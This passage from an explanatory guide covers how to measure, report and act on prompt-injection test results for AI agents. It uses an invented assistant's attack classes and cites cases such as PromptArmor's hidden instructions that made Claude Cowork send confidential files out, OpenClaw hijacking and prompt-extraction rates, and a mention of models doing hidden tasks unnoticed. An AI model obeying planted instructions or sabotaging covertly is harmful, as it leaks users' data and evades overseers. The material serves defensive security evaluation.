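For class A, the company chooses another fix suggested by the adaptive test, a rule that lets the assistant send a customer only that customer's own data. Suppose the rule costs $15,000 a year to run and would lower the success rate from 6% to 1%. It would then save 5% × $20,000, or $1,000, per attack, and cover its cost if at least 15 attacks arrive in a year. The company therefore only needs to judge whether to expect at least 15 attacks a year, even if its estimate of 50 is wrong. The 1% is a forecast until the testers have attacked the new configuration.

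In class B, most of the remaining protection comes from staff who confirm changes and may approve a false one. To limit the damage, the company decides to hold every change of bank details for a day and phone the customer on a number it already had. Attackers would fool the assistant as often as before, but if the call reduced the average cost of a successful attack to $1,000, the expected loss would fall from $9,000 to $600.

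The company accepts the risk in class C. The $100 doesn't include the help that disclosure gives an attacker in the other classes. For class A, the 35% result already accounts for that help, because the adaptive attacker had the instructions and the tool list. The company has no such result for class B, so the acceptance depends on the damage limit in that class. A named manager signs the acceptance, with a date for review.

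Class D needs a different approach because a single leak could cost $500,000. The formula gives the same result for a one-in-50 chance of losing that sum as for a certain loss of $10,000, but a small company could survive only the $10,000 loss. It should therefore set limits on both its largest single loss and its average yearly loss. More testing could lower the ceiling, but even the 299 scenarios needed for a 1% bound would leave it at $25,000 a year.

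Removing the capability is more reliable. If the assistant uses one account that can read every mailbox, the developers can instead limit each session to the permissions of the logged-in user. Managers can then no longer search their whole team's mail through the assistant, but no wording can make it open a mailbox that the session has no permission to read. Testers still have to check that the permissions work and that nothing from one user's session remains in the assistant's memory when the next user logs in.

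In *Claude Opus 4.8 Is Not Safer Than 4.7. Its Harness Is*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card, Han Heloir Yan recommends giving agents as few permissions as possible and allowing outgoing traffic only to listed addresses, so that even a successful injection does little harm.

Such a list has to be narrow. VentureBeat describes an attack on Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that works with a user's files. Security researchers at PromptArmor hid instructions in a document, and the agent sent confidential files out through Anthropic's own service address, which the sandbox allowed.

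### Wording the result

A report should give each class its own row and show which tests the team did not run.

| Attack class (invented) | Broken in five replayed runs, before and after | 95% interval after the fixes | Broken by the adaptive attacker in 150 attempts | Yearly loss at the assumed exposure | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sending data out | 28 and 6 of 40 | 7% to 29% | 14 of 40 | $60,000 | Fix again |
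| B, unauthorised record changes | 20 and 2 of 40 | 1% to 17% | Not run | $9,000 | Limit the damage |
| C, disclosure of its instructions and tools | 34 and 19 of 40 | 33% to 63% | Not run | $6,000 | Accept until March 2027 |
| D, leaks between users | 8 and 0 of 40 | At most 26%, counted by technique | Not run | At most $650,000 | Remove the capability |

The table describes the configuration that the testers attacked. The decisions will change that configuration, so the company cannot report the lower losses it hopes for as if it had measured them.

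Most readers will see only a sentence or two, and those need the same care. A correctly worded claim for class A might read:

> We tested configuration H-3 of the office assistant from 7 to 18 September 2026. We ran 40 scenarios, five times each, in which an attacker tries to send data out. The attacker succeeded at least once in six scenarios (15%; 95% interval 7% to 29% if the scenarios are independent), compared with 28 before the fixes. An attacker who could revise the attacks and had 150 attempts per scenario succeeded in 14. With no attack, the assistant completed 90% of its ordinary tasks. These results apply only to H-3 and to attackers with similar access and resources.

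Readers would probably take the shorter statement "The assistant blocks 85% of data theft" to mean that it blocks 85% of attack emails. The 85% is the share of scenarios in which the assistant resisted all five runs of a prepared attack. The shorter statement also leaves out the result for adaptive attacks, which is more relevant to a company with determined enemies.

A rate is ambiguous without its denominator, and a single document can contain several. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 uses at least four:

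- In the ART benchmark, the rate is the probability that an attacker finds a working attack within a given number of attempts.
- In a one-week contest for paid attackers, it is the share of all submitted attempts.
- In coding and computer use, the 200-attempt rate is the share of attacker goals reached at least once.
- In the browser tests, the rate per attempt counts only the injections that the model actually saw.

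The contest's results for Claude models also cannot be compared directly with those for other companies' models. The Claude models ran without the protections in Anthropic's products, while the others ran in their production configurations, which may have included safeguards.

Results from different years may not be comparable even when they come from the same benchmark. For Opus 4.6 with thinking off, Anthropic reports a success rate of 14.8% at 100 attempts on indirect attacks, which reach the agent through content it reads. The rate for Opus 4.5 on the same test is 16.5%, so the two models are almost level. Using The Decoder's 63% for Opus 4.5, also at 100 attempts, would make the improvement look much larger, but that figure predates corrections that Anthropic and Gray Swan made to faults in the grading. It may also include direct attacks and jailbreaks, because the Opus 4.5 card has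 a chart that includes them and The Decoder does not specify which chart it used.

The attacker affects the measured success rate as much as the grading does. In the original test, no attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 operating a computer with thinking on. Using a stronger attacker supplied by Gray Swan, Anthropic then measured attack success rates against the same model of 28.0% on one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Reporting only the first result, without naming the attacker, would have been accurate but very misleading.

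Buyers often cannot get this much detail. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four AI developers in 2026. Anthropic reported injection results for four kinds of use, with repeated attempts for three of them. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks on one kind of use, and Google published no injection benchmark for the Gemini 3 series. A buyer who receives only one score should ask how many attempts it covers and which safeguards were in place.

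### A worked example: EarlyCore's test of OpenClaw

In *OpenClaw Security Testing*, a post on the product-launch site Product Hunt, Aldea reports that the security vendor EarlyCore ran 629 tests on a "fully hardened" OpenClaw agent with all the recommended security controls switched on.

| Attack class | Reported success rate |
|---|---|
| Hijacking | 80% |
| Tool discovery | 77% |
| Extraction of the system prompt | 74% |
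| Server-side request forgery (making a server fetch an address that the attacker cannot reach directly) | 70% |
| Exploiting overreliance | 57% |
| Excessive agency | 33% |
| Data leaks between sessions | 28% |

The separate success rates are useful, but ranking attacks by them can mislead because they don't measure damage. Leaks between sessions have the lowest rate but could easily do more damage than tool discovery, which succeeded nearly three times as often. If class D attacks succeeded against the invented assistant 28% of the time, the expected loss from them would be 5 × 28% × $500,000, or $700,000 a year.

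The post links to a fuller account of the method on EarlyCore's website. It leaves out several things a reader would need to know before relying on the figures.

| What the reader needs | What the post gives | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tests in each class | The total | An 80% rate has a 95% interval of 71% to 87% with 90 independent tests, but 58% to 92% with 20 |
| Model and OpenClaw version | Neither | In the tests by Wang and colleagues, OpenClaw's rate for data theft was 0% with one model and 20% with another |
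| Settings of each defence, and proof that it was live | Nine layers, five of them named | A filter in logging mode blocks nothing |
| Attempts allowed per test | Nothing | 80% on the first attempt is far worse than 80% within 100 |
| Definition of success, and who or what judged it | Class names only | "Hijacking" could mean a completed action or a suspicious reply |
| Source of the attacks, and whether they adapted | Nothing | A known attack and a new one test different things |
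| Ordinary tasks completed | Nothing | The defences may have made the agent less useful |

Aldea reports a 100% attack success rate against the unhardened agent, and this baseline also needs an explanation. If it covers all 629 tests, the testers may have kept only attacks that had already worked. Some of those would fail on a second try even without hardening, so the fall from 100% would exaggerate the benefit of the defences. Alternatively, the success check may have been too easy to satisfy.

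Aldea describes himself on the site as building a security platform, so he has a commercial interest in the post's conclusion that agents need continuous security testing. This does not make the figures wrong, and much better documented studies support the post's conclusion that hardening helps but is not enough. The post gives anyone running OpenClaw a good reason to test their own installation, but they cannot use its figures to predict the success rate there.

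A published configuration record would also protect the developers of the tested agent. In an account of its security work, OpenClaw discusses a different test, in which 20 researchers attacked six of its agents for two weeks. OpenClaw accepts that the test found ugly failures but objects to how the researchers had set up the software. Outsiders cannot judge such a dispute without a record of the settings.

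### When a result expires

A retest measures one configuration at one time. Replacing the model with a newer version can make the agent easier to attack, as Anthropic found when it compared Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.7. All the results in the table are with thinking on.

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| ART benchmark, success within 100 attempts | 6.0% | 9.6% |
| Coding, one attempt, no safeguards | 2.34% | 7.03% |
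| Computer use, success within 200 attempts, no safeguards | 7.14% (1 of 14) | 50.0% (7 of 14) |
| Computer use, success within 200 attempts, with safeguards | 14.29% (2 of 14) | 57.1% (8 of 14) |
| Browser, share of attempts, no safeguards | 40.0% | 31.5% |
| Browser, share of attempts, with safeguards | 4.2% | 0.5% |

The rise on the ART benchmark is weak evidence by itself. The benchmark has only 19 scenarios, and Anthropic warns that its newest models have nearly saturated it, which makes the measurements noisy. The computer-use result is stronger evidence. If the six additional cases were the only ones that changed, McNemar's exact test gives *p* = 0.03.

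The browser results improved, but those attacks targeted Opus 4.7, so the comparison probably favours the newer model. Anthropic also says that Opus 4.8 mistakes harmless content for an attack less often, so some customers may reasonably prefer it.

With safeguards on, attacks broke Opus 4.8 in eight computer-use cases and Opus 4.7 in two. Anthropic's summary says the safeguards bring the system "in line with Opus 4.7", which fits the browser results but not these. Yan goes further and says Anthropic's products are strictly more secure than the unprotected figures indicate, but the computer-use results don't support that either. A company that upgraded the model in the invented assistant could not assume that its old result still held, or that its existing filters would offset any added risk.

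The report should therefore list the changes that end its validity, with the tests that each one requires.

| Change to the invented assistant | What the company must repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, substitute model or reasoning setting | The whole battery on the old and new configurations, then the adaptive test |
| New framework version | The same |
| New tool, permission or source of outside text | New scenarios for that route, a replay of every class it could affect, and an adaptive test of the new route |
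| Change to the system prompt, a filter or the confirmation step | The check that the control is live, the whole battery and the ordinary tasks |
| A newly published technique that the battery lacks | New held-out scenarios that use it |
| More attackers or more valuable data | The loss calculation and the decisions, but not the attacks |
| No known change for six months | The whole battery and the adaptive test, because a hosted model can change unannounced |

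Switching off a protection also belongs on the list, although it is not usually considered an upgrade. The Decoder points out that Opus 5's zero attack success rate in the browser tests holds only with auto mode on, so a user who turns it off is no longer using the product that Anthropic tested.

Anthropic has published such conditions for a different risk, that a model might sabotage the company's own work. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 lists events that would invalidate its conclusions. These include the model scoring above 60% on a test of carrying out hidden tasks unnoticed, and the number of technical staff who can see in detail how a model behaves falling below 25. VentureBeat advises buyers to ask every vendor for an equivalent list.

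Conditions on accepting a risk are most useful when somebody can check them without having to use judgement. For class C, each exposure costs the invented company an average of 30% × $100, or $30. The manager who accepts that risk could specify that the acceptance ends if the company logs more than 1,000 attempts in a year, because the expected loss would then exceed $30,000, five times the amount the manager agreed to.
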